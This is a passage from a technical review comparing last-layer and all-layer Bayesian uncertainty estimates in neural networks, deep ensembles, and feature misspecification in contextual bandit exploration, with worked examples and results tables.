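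The benefit of pretraining can be uneven. CLIPN, the pretrained method in the adjacent-class test, uses a network that learned to match images with captions. It detected held-out cars and foods better than a classifier trained on those datasets' own labels. Captions on the web often name a car's make and model or a particular dish. On faces, the best of CLIPN's three scoring rules reached only 0.587. Yang and colleagues looked at pretraining images with "angry" in the caption and found that one showed a fist and many showed no face.

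## Does adding uncertainty about earlier layers help?

A last-layer posterior treats the features as known, so an obvious remedy is to model uncertainty in the weights that produce them too. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) start from the same approximation but reach opposite conclusions about whether this helps. Wilson and colleagues found that including every layer made no practical difference. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found that ignoring the earlier layers makes the uncertainty too small, and that correcting for them improves results.

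### Linearising a trained network

A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, but it is nearly linear for small changes to them. Write θ̂ for the trained weights and g(x) for the gradient of the output at x, a vector with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. Then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

This is a linear model whose features are the entries of g(x). With the prior θ − θ̂ ~ N(0, α²I), the regression formula applies as before, and the epistemic variance is

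g(x)ᵀ(GᵀG/σ² + I/α²)⁻¹g(x)

where the rows of G are the gradients at the training inputs.

The gradient of wᵀφ(x) with respect to w is φ(x), so linearising in the last-layer weights alone gives the ordinary Bayesian last layer. Its kernel, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), has the name conjugate kernel. Linearising in all the weights gives the neural tangent kernel,

g(x)ᵀg(x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) + h(x)ᵀh(x′)

where h(x) is the gradient with respect to the earlier weights. With the same prior and noise level, the all-layer variance is never smaller than the last-layer variance. If someone told the model the exact values of the earlier weights, only the last-layer uncertainty would remain, and in a linear-Gaussian model extra information can't increase the variance.

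In the running example, suppose the feature map is φ(x) = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, the output is wφ(x), and training on the 100 points with x₁ = x₂ ended at w = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. The network ignores x₂, so φ(x) = x₁, and the last-layer standard deviation at (1, −1) is still 0.01. But the gradient of the output with respect to (w, v₁, v₂) is g(x) = (x₁, x₁, x₂), which includes x₂ because a small change in v₂ would change the output in proportion to x₂. The training gradients all lie along (1, 1, 1), while the gradient at (1, −1) is (1, 1, −1). With α = 1, the variance there is about 2.67, which gives a standard deviation of 1.63. The network still predicts 1 when the true value is −1, an error of 1.2 standard deviations. At (1, 1), where x₁ = x₂ as in training, the standard deviation remains 0.01.

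So uncertainty about earlier weights can expose a representation error that no score computed from φ(x) could detect, but only if a small change to the trained network would make use of the missing information. If x₂ never enters the network, there is no v₂ to be uncertain about. A ReLU unit that outputs zero at every relevant input also has zero gradient there, so it has no effect on the linearised model, even though a larger change to its weights might turn it into the feature the task needs. The linearised model is also still Bayesian linear regression, so its variance responds to residuals and extra data in the same way as before.

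### Little difference in practice

Wilson and colleagues first compare the two kernels in theory, using a fully connected network with random, untrained weights. They let the number of training points and the width of every layer grow together in fixed proportions. They measure each kernel by its Bayes free energy, the negative log marginal likelihood, where lower is better. With a suitable prior, both kernels approach the lowest possible value, about 1.42 per training point, when the layers are much wider than the number of points. Only the tangent kernel also approaches it when the points vastly outnumber the units in each layer. This second case is relevant in practice because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.

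The labels in this theory are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. The value 1.42, or (1 + ln 2π)/2, is the entropy of one such draw, and a model reaches it by treating every label as separate noise. Because there is no function to learn, a feature map cannot be missing information needed to predict the labels. This is a second reason, besides the untrained weights, that the theorem does not apply directly to representation errors.

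They also tracked the free energy during training and found that the last layer's eventually fell below the full network's. But this had to happen wherever the two kernels shared the same prior variance and noise level, as they did in the tests on real regression data. The model is centred on the trained network's predictions, so the term for the fit to the labels vanishes as the residuals do. The two free energies then differ only in ½ log|K + cI|, where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs and c is the same for both. The tangent kernel's matrix equals the conjugate kernel's plus a positive semidefinite matrix, so this term can't be smaller for the tangent kernel. Lower variance at the training inputs therefore lowers the free energy, and the variance anywhere else does not affect it.

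The experiments on test data are more informative. Wilson and colleagues draw a sample from either posterior by perturbing the chosen weights at random and then training the linearised model until it fits the training data again. They usually draw ten samples and measure the spread of the predictions. The procedure assumes no label noise, so no spread would remain in any direction of feature space that the data fully determine. Some spread remains in the last layer because the trained features barely vary in many directions, and training stops before it has removed the perturbation there. The last-layer score therefore largely measures how far φ(x) extends into directions in which the training features barely vary.

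Last-layer uncertainty had the better average negative log-likelihood on seven of nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems. This measure penalises inaccurate predictions and badly judged confidence, so lower values are better. Most differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but on a dataset of songs the last layer scored clearly better, with 0.40 against 0.65.

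For images, the researchers tested how well the variance of the predicted class's probability separates correct predictions from mistakes and from predictions on unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50 networks. They did not run the ensemble on ImageNet because it required too much compute.

| Trained on | Test | All layers | Last layer | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mistakes | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
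| CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mistakes | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar images | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
| House numbers | Mistakes | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.847 |
| House numbers | Unfamiliar images | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet | Mistakes | 0.813 | 0.811 | – |
| ImageNet | Unfamiliar images | 0.796 | 0.773 | – |

Wilson and colleagues describe deep ensembles as the strongest method overall, but ensembles were not consistently ahead on this score. Their advantage for unfamiliar images was clearer with mutual information, a second score that also measures disagreement between samples. On that score, the ensemble beat both linearised methods on all three datasets where it was run. On house numbers, for example, it scored 0.957, against 0.935 for all layers and 0.906 for the last layer. The ensemble was also far slower, taking almost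 48 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with under eight minutes for all layers and 34 seconds for the last layer.

Across the eight image experiments, some of which used smaller networks, the all-layer method was on average 1% to 2% better than the last-layer method at detecting unfamiliar images and about 1% worse at detecting mistakes. Neither method was consistently better. For the GPT-2 film-review classifier, the all-layer method detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.842 ± 0.015, compared with 0.823 ± 0.025 for the last-layer method, which was about ten times faster.

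Wilson and colleagues conclude from these results that epistemic uncertainty arises "not in the feature representations, but rather in how the features are used". The experiments support using the method that needs less computation on tasks like these, but the conclusion about where uncertainty arises is much harder to justify. Both methods make small changes to one trained network, so they can rank inputs about equally well and still miss the same errors in its features.

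### A wider prior on the same features

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues aim to approximate the all-layer variance with about as much computation as a last-layer method. Their method, Rich-BLL, assumes that the earlier-layer gradients are roughly a linear function of the features.

It first computes φ(x) and h(x) at the training inputs and finds the matrix A that minimises

Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − Aφ(xᵢ)‖²

It then replaces h(x) with Aφ(x) everywhere. The tangent kernel becomes φ(x)ᵀ(I + AᵀA)φ(x′), which involves only the features. The method factors I + AᵀA as LLᵀ and runs ordinary Bayesian linear regression on the new features Lᵀφ(x). In a large network h(x) has millions of entries, so the researchers compress it with a random projection that approximately preserves inner products. They can also fit A and the posterior on a random subset of the data. With 40% of the training points, the regression results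 hardly changed.

In terms of the original features, the epistemic variance is

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ(x)

This is the last-layer formula with the prior covariance I replaced by I + AᵀA. AᵀA is nonnegative in every direction, so the new prior is at least as wide as the old one, and the variance never falls below that of the standard last layer. This result is the paper's central theorem. The increase is largest along directions of feature space where the earlier-layer gradients change quickly.

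On each of five regression datasets, Rich-BLL had a better negative log-likelihood than the standard last layer. The table also includes the variational last layer of Harrison and colleagues and a deep ensemble.

| Dataset | Standard last layer | Rich-BLL | Variational last layer | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
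| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

When the model was trained on red wines and had to flag white ones, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.88 to 0.91 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble also scored 0.65 on CIFAR-100. Rich-BLL also did much better than the standard last layer in a bandit problem, where an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to try.

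These gains can't come from detecting inputs that the feature map has merged. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then Lᵀφ(x) = Lᵀφ(x′), so the two inputs still get the same variance. In the example with v₂ = 0, the earlier-layer gradient is h(x) = (x₁, x₂). Every training point has x₁ = x₂, so A = (1, 1)ᵀ reproduces the training gradients exactly. The prior variance on w rises from 1 to 3, but 100 labels already determine w, and the standard deviation at (1, −1) remains 0.01. Full linearisation gave 1.63 because it keeps the one part of the tangent kernel that makes the standard deviation large at this point, which the approximation removes.

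Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the difference between Rich-BLL's variance and the all-layer variance in terms of the errors in predicting h(x) at the training and test inputs. They show that a few directions account for most of the tangent kernel on the data in their networks, and take this as a sign that both errors should be small. In the example, a single direction accounts for the whole kernel at the training inputs, and the training error is zero. But at (1, −1), the true gradient is (1, −1) and Rich-BLL approximates it as (1, 1). A small error at the training inputs therefore doesn't show that the approximation holds for an input that varies in a way the training data didn't.

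### Why the two papers disagree

Part of the disagreement concerns the prior variance. In their regression experiments, Wilson and colleagues scaled each method's variance using validation data, which corrects any overall tendency for it to be too small. In a toy regression problem, they set the scales by hand, giving the last layer a prior variance of 2,000 and the full network 200. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' formulas give the standard last layer a prior variance of 1. They describe choosing the noise variance for their regression experiments, but not a prior variance. The last layer can therefore underestimate uncertainty at a given prior variance, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found, and still match the full network with a better one.

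A wider prior can improve detection as well as calibration. It raises the variance along directions that the training data barely cover and leaves it almost unchanged along the others, so unfamiliar inputs stand out more. A standard last layer with a tuned prior might achieve some of Rich-BLL's gains without any gradients. The variational last layer, which is uncertain only about last-layer weights, reached 0.95 on the wine test, close to Rich-BLL's 0.96. It also trains its features differently, so the width of its distribution may not fully explain its score.

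The choice of network probably matters more than either correction. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Wilson and colleagues' last-layer score was 0.896, compared with 0.62 for the standard last layer in the other paper. The tests differ because Wilson and colleagues left out familiar images that the network misclassified, but the gap is still many times larger than the 0.03 that Rich-BLL added.

Neither paper separates representation errors from readout errors. The regression test sets are random samples of the same data used to train the features, so they rarely contain differences that were absent from the training data. The image tests mix readout errors, which a new last layer could correct, with representation errors, which it could not. A method that detected every readout error but no representation errors could therefore score well on all these tests.

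Some evidence from language models suggests that gradients for all the weights can miss ordinary factual errors. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) measured epistemic uncertainty by the squared length of the gradient, ‖g(x)‖². On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this score's AUROC for identifying wrong answers was 0.52 ± 0.07 across four models, close to guessing. Asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.69. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model may be wrong about a fact even when plausible settings of its weights agree.

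This is a weaker test than full linearisation, however. Using the squared length alone assumes equal, independent uncertainty about every weight. The researchers made this assumption because users rarely have a language model's training data. Without those data, the score can't take into account which directions training covered. In the running example, comparison with the training gradients separated the familiar input, where g is (1, 1, 1), from the unfamiliar one, where g is (1, 1, −1). The squared length of g is 3 at both inputs, so it can't separate them.

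### Putting the randomness earlier

Another option is to keep most weights fixed but treat some in earlier layers as uncertain. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proved in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that a sufficiently wide network predicting n numbers can approximate any continuous conditional distribution arbitrarily closely with only n random biases, provided the randomness enters before the last layer.

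The proof uses the fact that applying a suitable function F(x, η) to the input x and independent Gaussian noise η can generate a random outcome y. If F is continuous, a wide enough network can approximate it. The network therefore only has to carry both x and η in some hidden layer, and the later layers can approximate F. A random last layer can't do this in general, because with fixed features and Gaussian weights the output is Gaussian at every input. At the fork in the road described earlier, it could not give left and right separate probability peaks. Classification is an exception, since a fixed network can output the class probabilities directly.

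The theorem requires the hidden layer to preserve x exactly, and the architectures in the proof include enough fixed units to ensure this. If the network merges two inputs before the noise enters, later layers cannot distinguish them. The theorem also concerns which distributions a network can express, including ordinary randomness in the outcome. It does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that the uncertainty will be larger where data are missing.

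Sharma and colleagues also compared partly and fully random networks on eight datasets, using four methods to approximate the posterior. Fully random networks were not systematically better, although which layers were best to make random depended on the method. In one small network, they kept the trained weights of the later layers and sampled only the first hidden layer's weights. This was about seven times faster than sampling every weight and represented uncertainty equally well.

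This is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' view that a posterior over all the weights may be unnecessary, but it gives no reason to prefer the last layer. In the running example, which weights are uncertain matters more than how many. The standard deviation at (1, −1) is 1.41 if v₁ and v₂ are uncertain and w is fixed at 1, but 0.01 if only w is uncertain.

### Training several networks

A deep ensemble goes further than small changes around one solution. Each member learns its own feature map, so one member can keep a distinction that another discards. For a classifier, a common measure of their disagreement is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member,

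H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

where H is entropy. Suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's has 0.47, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both members give each class 0.5, the total uncertainty is the same but the disagreement is zero.

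Different starting weights don't guarantee useful differences between ensemble members' predictions. For example, if members predict v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ and are trained by gradient descent only on points where x₁ = x₂, every training step changes v₁ and v₂ by the same amount. The prediction at (1, −1), which is v₁ − v₂, therefore keeps its starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the members' predictions there have a standard deviation of 1.41. If the weights' standard deviation is 0.1, the predictions' is only 0.14 around a mean of 0, and the truth, −1, is about seven standard deviations away. The starting scale acts much like a prior width, but people usually choose it to make training work well, without considering uncertainty.

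The members of an ensemble can also share a bias, as in the deep ensembles that Jiménez and colleagues tested. For example, if they all learn to recognise waterbirds by the water, they will agree that a photo of an empty lake shows a waterbird.

Disagreement can also shrink as models grow, which Kirsch (2025) calls epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. The effect is easiest to see when each member is itself an ensemble. As these ensembles grow, their averages all approach the expected prediction over all possible training runs, so the ensembles stop disagreeing even though the individual networks still differ. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles of increasing size. As the ensembles grew, they disagreed less about house numbers, and detection became modestly worse.

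Something similar happened without any explicit grouping. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. When the networks became 128 times wider, their average disagreement about the clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110, while accuracy on digits remained around 98%. Disagreement also fell on the digits, so it could still separate clothing from digits, and the AUROC for doing so rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. However, a warning threshold chosen for a small model could miss many of the same inputs in a large one, because the absolute level of disagreement is lower. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who described the effect in 2024, found clearly worse detection for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

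The cause is uncertain. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts as an ensemble internally, averaging over many parts that would disagree if we could see them separately. He also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, where he argues that all starting weights lead to the same function, though he calls the connection speculative. That argument requires the networks' initial outputs to be negligible. Otherwise, part of each network's random starting function can persist in regions away from the data, as v₁ − v₂ did in the example above.

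To test the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of its weights. The sets were chosen to differ as much as possible while the smaller networks still classified the digits well. The networks' average disagreement about clothing was 0.086, not far below the 0.114 of ten separately trained networks of the same width as the original. So one network can contain a good deal of hidden disagreement, but here it detected clothing slightly less well than the entropy of the original network's own class probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.827 compared with 0.843.

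## What happens when an agent explores on this uncertainty?

In the tests so far, researchers chose the data in advance, so a poor uncertainty estimate led only to an unreliable warning. Some agents use their uncertainty to decide what to try next, and they learn only from what they have tried. An error in the features can then keep such an agent from ever collecting the data that would reveal it.

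The contextual bandit is the simplest setting for studying this question. In each round, the agent sees a context x, such as facts about a visitor to a website, and chooses one of k actions, such as which article to show. It receives a reward for that action and never learns what reward the other actions would have given. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always taking the best action for the context. To keep regret low, the agent has to try actions it is unsure about, but no longer than necessary.

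Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores by drawing one set of weights at random from the posterior. The agent takes the action that would be best if those weights were right, then updates the posterior with the reward. An action of uncertain value sometimes gets a high sampled value, so the agent tries it. As the posterior narrows, the agent tries inferior actions less often. If the posterior narrows too early, the agent may stop trying the best action.

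### Neural-linear Thompson sampling

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, combined Thompson sampling with the neural-linear model. Each action has its own Bayesian linear regression, and all the regressions use the features of one shared network. For a given action, let Φ hold the features from the t rounds in which the agent chose it, and Y the rewards. The posterior covers both the weights w and the noise variance σ²:

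w given σ² ~ N(w̄, σ²Σ), with Σ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ and w̄ = ΣΦᵀY

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(a, b), with a = a₀ + t/2 and b = b₀ + ½(YᵀY − w̄ᵀΣ⁻¹w̄)

The inverse-gamma is a distribution over positive numbers with mean b/(a − 1). The constants λ, a₀ and b₀ set the prior. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Compute φ(x) for the new context.
2. For each action, draw a noise variance, then draw weights using that variance.
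3. Take the action with the highest value of wᵀφ(x) and observe its reward.
4. Add the new features and reward to that action's regression.
5. Every 20 rounds, train the network a little more on all the data so far, recompute the features of every past context, and rebuild the regressions.

The method updates its regressions immediately and exactly with each reward, but it updates the features only occasionally. Between feature updates, the agent explores as if the current features were correct.

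The bracket in the formula for b is mostly the sum of squared residuals, so the agent explores more when the features fit an action's rewards badly. This extra exploration is not specific to the contexts where the fit is bad.

### The 2018 comparison

Riquelme and colleagues compared this method with many others on bandit problems built from real data. In one problem, the agent decides whether to eat a mushroom. Eating a safe one earns a reward of 5, and eating a poisonous one earns 5 or −35 with equal probability. In others, the agent identifies the state of a space shuttle's radiator system (Statlog) or a type of forest (Covertype), chooses among investment portfolios, or recommends jokes. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

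| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Portfolios | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear | 2.22 | 0.91 | 29.91 | 11.44 | 75.43 |
| Network, always taking the highest prediction | 6.68 | 2.85 | 27.74 | 12.73 | 69.93 |
| Ten networks, sampling one each round | 5.60 | 0.65 | 26.23 | 9.21 | 73.38 |
| Variational posterior over all weights | 3.57 | 12.61 | 58.19 | 22.55 | 71.43 |
| Linear Thompson sampling on raw contexts | 2.37 | 7.34 | 34.00 | 5.66 | 61.87 |

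Neural-linear did well on the mushroom data and the Statlog shuttle data. It did worse than the same kind of network with no deliberate exploration on the Covertype forest data and the joke data, and clearly worse than a linear model of the raw context on the portfolio and joke data. The portfolio rewards were linear in the context by construction, so learned features could only hurt performance there. The linear model had the best average rank of all the algorithms across the benchmark, although it could not represent the Statlog or Covertype rewards well.

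Riquelme and colleagues traced the variational method's poor results mainly to incomplete training, rather than to its uncertainty about every weight. An agent has to act every round, so it has no time to train an approximate posterior to convergence after each reward. To check this explanation, they applied the variational method to a linear model, for which they could compute the best variational approximation directly. More training steps reduced regret, and the number of steps mattered far more than the gap between the best approximation and the exact posterior. Neural-linear avoids the problem because its regression needs no iterative training.

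Neural-linear has been described this way: "in some sense, it knows what it knows". That is fair for the last-layer weights if the features are right.

### The wheel bandit

Some of the real datasets required little exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, where they could adjust how much was needed. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. Action 1 is safe, with an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four actions have an average reward of 1.0 within a distance δ of the centre. Beyond that distance, one of the four has an average reward of 50, depending on which quarter of the disc the point is in, and the other three stay at 1.0. With δ = 0.95, only 9.75% of contexts fall in the outer ring, so early experience can easily lead an agent to treat action 1 as always best.

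Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used the same problem in 2026 to test Rich-BLL, their last-layer method with a wider prior. The table shows regret as a percentage of the regret from random play.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian last layer | 1.20 | 1.95 | 5.30 | 12.10 | 55.80 |
| Neural-linear | 1.10 | 1.77 | 4.32 | 11.42 | 52.64 |
| Linear model of the raw coordinates | 1.12 | 1.80 | 5.06 | 8.99 | 37.77 |
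| Variational last layer | 0.46 | 0.89 | 2.54 | 4.82 | 24.44 |
| Rich-BLL | 0.48 | 0.92 | 2.60 | 4.70 | 21.80 |

The three middle rows come from earlier experiments, so small differences between rows may only reflect how the methods were implemented. But at δ = 0.95, the best two methods have less than half the regret of the plain last layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues take this as evidence that exploration benefits from uncertainty beyond the last layer. However, the variational last layer does almost as well using only last-layer uncertainty, so how a method trains its features and sets its prior may matter just as much.

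In the 2018 results, the choice of prior alone changed the regret by a factor of three, which is more than the difference between the plain last layer and Rich-BLL. Riquelme and colleagues ran neural-linear with several settings, two of which used the same network and training schedule but different priors. At δ = 0.95, the regret was 11.42 with the first prior and 35.97 with the second. A last-layer weight typically had a standard deviation of about 2.4 under the first prior and about 0.13 under the second, which they had tuned on the shuttle data. Rewards in the shuttle problem are 0 or 1, so small weights are reasonable there, but they leave little room for a reward of 50.

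Making more layers uncertain did not guarantee exploration either. The agent with ten networks scored 102.59 at δ = 0.95, about the same as a single network without deliberate exploration (104.72). An agent that always took action 1 would score about 120, which is worse than random play because random play sometimes earns the reward of 50. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ten networks made mostly similar predictions, so the agent got stuck on the safe action. Each network had its own feature map, but all were trained on the same unhelpful data.

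A good score on the wheel is also weak evidence that the features are right, because features that omit distance from the centre would be enough to match Rich-BLL. An agent with such features could still know which risky action belongs to each quarter of the disc. If it always took that action instead of the safe one, it would lose 0.2 on every context inside the inner disc and collect the 50 on every context outside it. Its regret would be 4.6% of random play's at δ = 0.95 and 20.9% at δ = 0.99, slightly lower than Rich-BLL's in both cases. Rich-BLL may have reached its scores differently, for example by learning the boundary after exploration that added to its regret.

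This also explains how a linear model of the raw coordinates can do so well. It can't represent the sudden jump in reward from 1 to 50 at the edge of a disc, but it can learn the direction in which each risky action gives the high reward. In the last 500 rounds at δ = 0.95, linear Thompson sampling on the raw coordinates and neural-linear each had about 5.5% of random play's regret.

### Regret when the features are wrong

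The wheel is forgiving because the errors inside the disc cost so little. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out how much regret a feature error can cause in general. They considered a bandit without contexts, in which each of k actions has a known vector of d features and the average rewards differ by at most 1. For the best possible choice of weights, let ε be the largest gap, over all actions, between the true average reward and the linear prediction. If the features can express the rewards exactly, ε is 0. An algorithm that repeatedly tests a well-chosen set of actions and eliminates the clearly inferior ones has regret over n rounds of at most

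C[√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n]

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

The first term is the reward lost while learning the weights. It grows roughly as √n, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The second term is the reward lost to the feature error, and it grows at least in proportion to n. Dividing it by n leaves ε√d log n, which more data does not reduce. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, for example, ε√d is 0.1 per round, ten times the error in the features. The log n comes from the chance of eliminating the best remaining action at each stage, and it disappears if the algorithm is given ε in advance.

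In ordinary prediction, where the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the average squared error is on the order of d/n + ε². The factor √d does not appear, so a small feature error has a small effect. An agent looking for the highest reward needs to know the value of one particular action, so a low average error is not enough. The feature errors at the actions it has tested can add up to a larger error at an untested action.

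Lattimore and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular feature vectors. Suppose each action has one of these vectors, and one action has a reward of ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) while the rest have a reward of zero. A linear function that points towards the good action is off by at most ε everywhere, so the features count as nearly correct. But the agent can't tell from the other actions' rewards where the good one is, so it has to try about half of them to find it.

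In problems with contexts, even a tiny feature error can mislead an agent completely. One example uses LinUCB, another common way to explore. LinUCB adds a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation to each predicted reward and takes the action with the highest total. The example has two features, and the true reward is a linear function of them with weights (½, −½), plus an error of at most ε. In each round of the first half, the agent has only one available action, with features (ε, 0) or (0, ε). The errors reverse the sign of both rewards, so the regression learns weights of about (−½, ½).

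In the second half, the agent chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and reward ½, and one with features (0, 0) and reward 0. It predicts a reward of −½ for the first action. If the first half had enough rounds, the agent's uncertainty is too small to raise that estimate above 0, so it chooses the second action every time. The feature errors in the first half were small in absolute terms, but the features were also small, so the errors in the weights were large. LinUCB can avoid this with an additional bonus for feature error, but computing the bonus requires the value of ε.

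### When a feature error is small enough

An agent can choose correctly with imperfect predictions if the best action is clearly better than the others. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) quantifies how much error is tolerable. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best action's average reward and that of any worse action. If ε is below roughly Δ/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, an agent can with high probability keep its total regret below a constant on the order of d²/Δ, however many rounds it plays. Above that threshold, there are problems in which every algorithm loses about Δ per round until it has had time to try most of the actions separately.

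The algorithm is a version of LinUCB that adds a reward to the regression only if the chosen action's uncertainty was above a threshold. It discards the other rewards because the possible effect of the feature error on the weights grows with the number of points in the regression. Once uncertainty is low, another point adds little information but still brings its own error.

In a test with 16 features, ε = 0.02 and Δ of about 0.18, the ordinary algorithm had a regret of 405 ± 77 after 10,000 rounds. The selective version, with a threshold of 0.05, had a regret of 236 ± 40 and added none in the last 1,000 rounds. With a threshold of 0.13, it discarded too much data and its average regret rose to 1,790. The best threshold was close to Δ/√d, which a user would not normally know. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves constant regret without Δ or ε as inputs, though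 its regret in this test was higher, at 748.

They also tried the method on features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In each round, the agent sees the features of one cat photograph and one dog photograph and earns a reward of 1 for picking the cat. The gap Δ is therefore 1, and with 512 features Δ/√d is about 0.044. They fitted a linear function to all the photographs, with a target of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and kept only the photographs it predicted to within a chosen error. Of 12,500 cat photographs, 10,316 were within 0.5, but only 2,408 were within 0.05.

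These features put most cats on the right side of a linear boundary, but fewer than one in five came close to meeting the theorem's condition. When the researchers allowed errors up to 0.5, no threshold gave results as good as those with smaller errors. So high classification accuracy on frozen features is weak evidence that an agent can explore safely with them.

### Choosing whether to trust the features

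One response is to let the agent choose whether to use the features. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm, proposed by Ghosh and colleagues in 2017, that first tests whether the rewards are linear in the features. If they seem to be, it uses the features. Otherwise, it ignores them and learns the value of each action separately. Ignoring bad features keeps them from permanently harming the agent's performance, but the agent then learns nothing about one action from trying another.

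The test can reveal a feature error because, unlike the epistemic variance alone, it compares predictions with rewards. But it can also lead to the wrong choice. In the 16-feature problem, where the features were nearly right, this algorithm's regret averaged 832, with a standard deviation of 880 across eight runs. The algorithm also requires a fixed set of actions that the agent can try repeatedly, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of the cat and dog experiment, where the features changed from round to round.

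The 2018 benchmark shows why such a choice would be useful. The raw context worked better for portfolios and jokes, and the network's features worked better for Statlog and Covertype. Neither model's posterior indicates which representation to use.

### Bad values and good behaviour

A large feature error does not always lead to bad decisions. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two arms, or actions. Each arm has a single feature, 3 for the first and 1 for the second, so the model predicts rewards of 3w and w. The true rewards are 20 and 18. Even the w that best fits both rewards is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between them.

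Suppose the agent has played the arms n₁ and n₂ times, without noise. Least squares gives

w = (3 × 20 × n₁ + 18 × n₂)/(9n₁ + n₂)

This is a weighted average of 20/3 and 18, the values of w that would fit each arm alone, so w is always between 6.7 and 18. Both predicted rewards are therefore positive, and the first arm's is always three times the second's, so the agent always prefers the first arm. That is the right choice, even though the agent's reward estimates may be badly wrong.

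Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of true rewards for which this works the robust region. Within it, LinUCB has regret on the order of √n, however large the feature error. The same is true of a simple agent that picks at random with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. This may partly explain why agents with crude value estimates often perform well in practice.

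Whether a problem is in the robust region depends on the true rewards, which the agent doesn't know. If the rewards in the example were 18 and 20, w would be between 6 and 20. The agent would still prefer the first arm, so it would lose 2 in reward every round. Its posterior would be equally narrow in both cases.

### Two contexts with the same features

No choice of weights helps when the feature map gives the same features to contexts with different best actions. Suppose contexts A and B are equally likely and have the same features. The first arm gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the second gives 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that sees only φ(x) can't average more than 0.5 per round, while the best policy gets 1. The regret is 0.5 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

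Based on the features alone, each arm's reward seems to average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent plays each arm 5,000 times, the posterior standard deviation of each average is about 0.5/√5,000, or 0.007. The agent is right to be sure of these averages, but its regret keeps growing at the same rate.

Retraining the network, as Neural-linear does, can repair this error if the agent has stored the original contexts and not just their features. The two arms look equally good, so the agent has no reason to abandon either, and its records will contain rewards for both arms in both contexts. A network that separates A from B predicts those rewards much better, so retraining tends to separate them. The regression on the new features can then learn the right arm for each context.

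Retraining may fail if the agent stops exploring too early. Suppose that B now occurs in only one round in 20, and the first arm pays 0.6 in both contexts. The second arm still pays 0 in A and 1 in B. With merged features, the second arm seems to pay 0.05 on average, so the agent soon stops trying it. If the agent has tried it 15 times by then, there is a 46% chance that none of those tries was in context B. In that case, the agent's data contain only rewards of 0.6 from the first arm and 0 from the second. Separating A from B would not improve any predictions of these rewards, so retraining on them does not favor separating the contexts, however often it is repeated. The agent loses 0.4 each time B occurs, or about 200 over 10,000 rounds.

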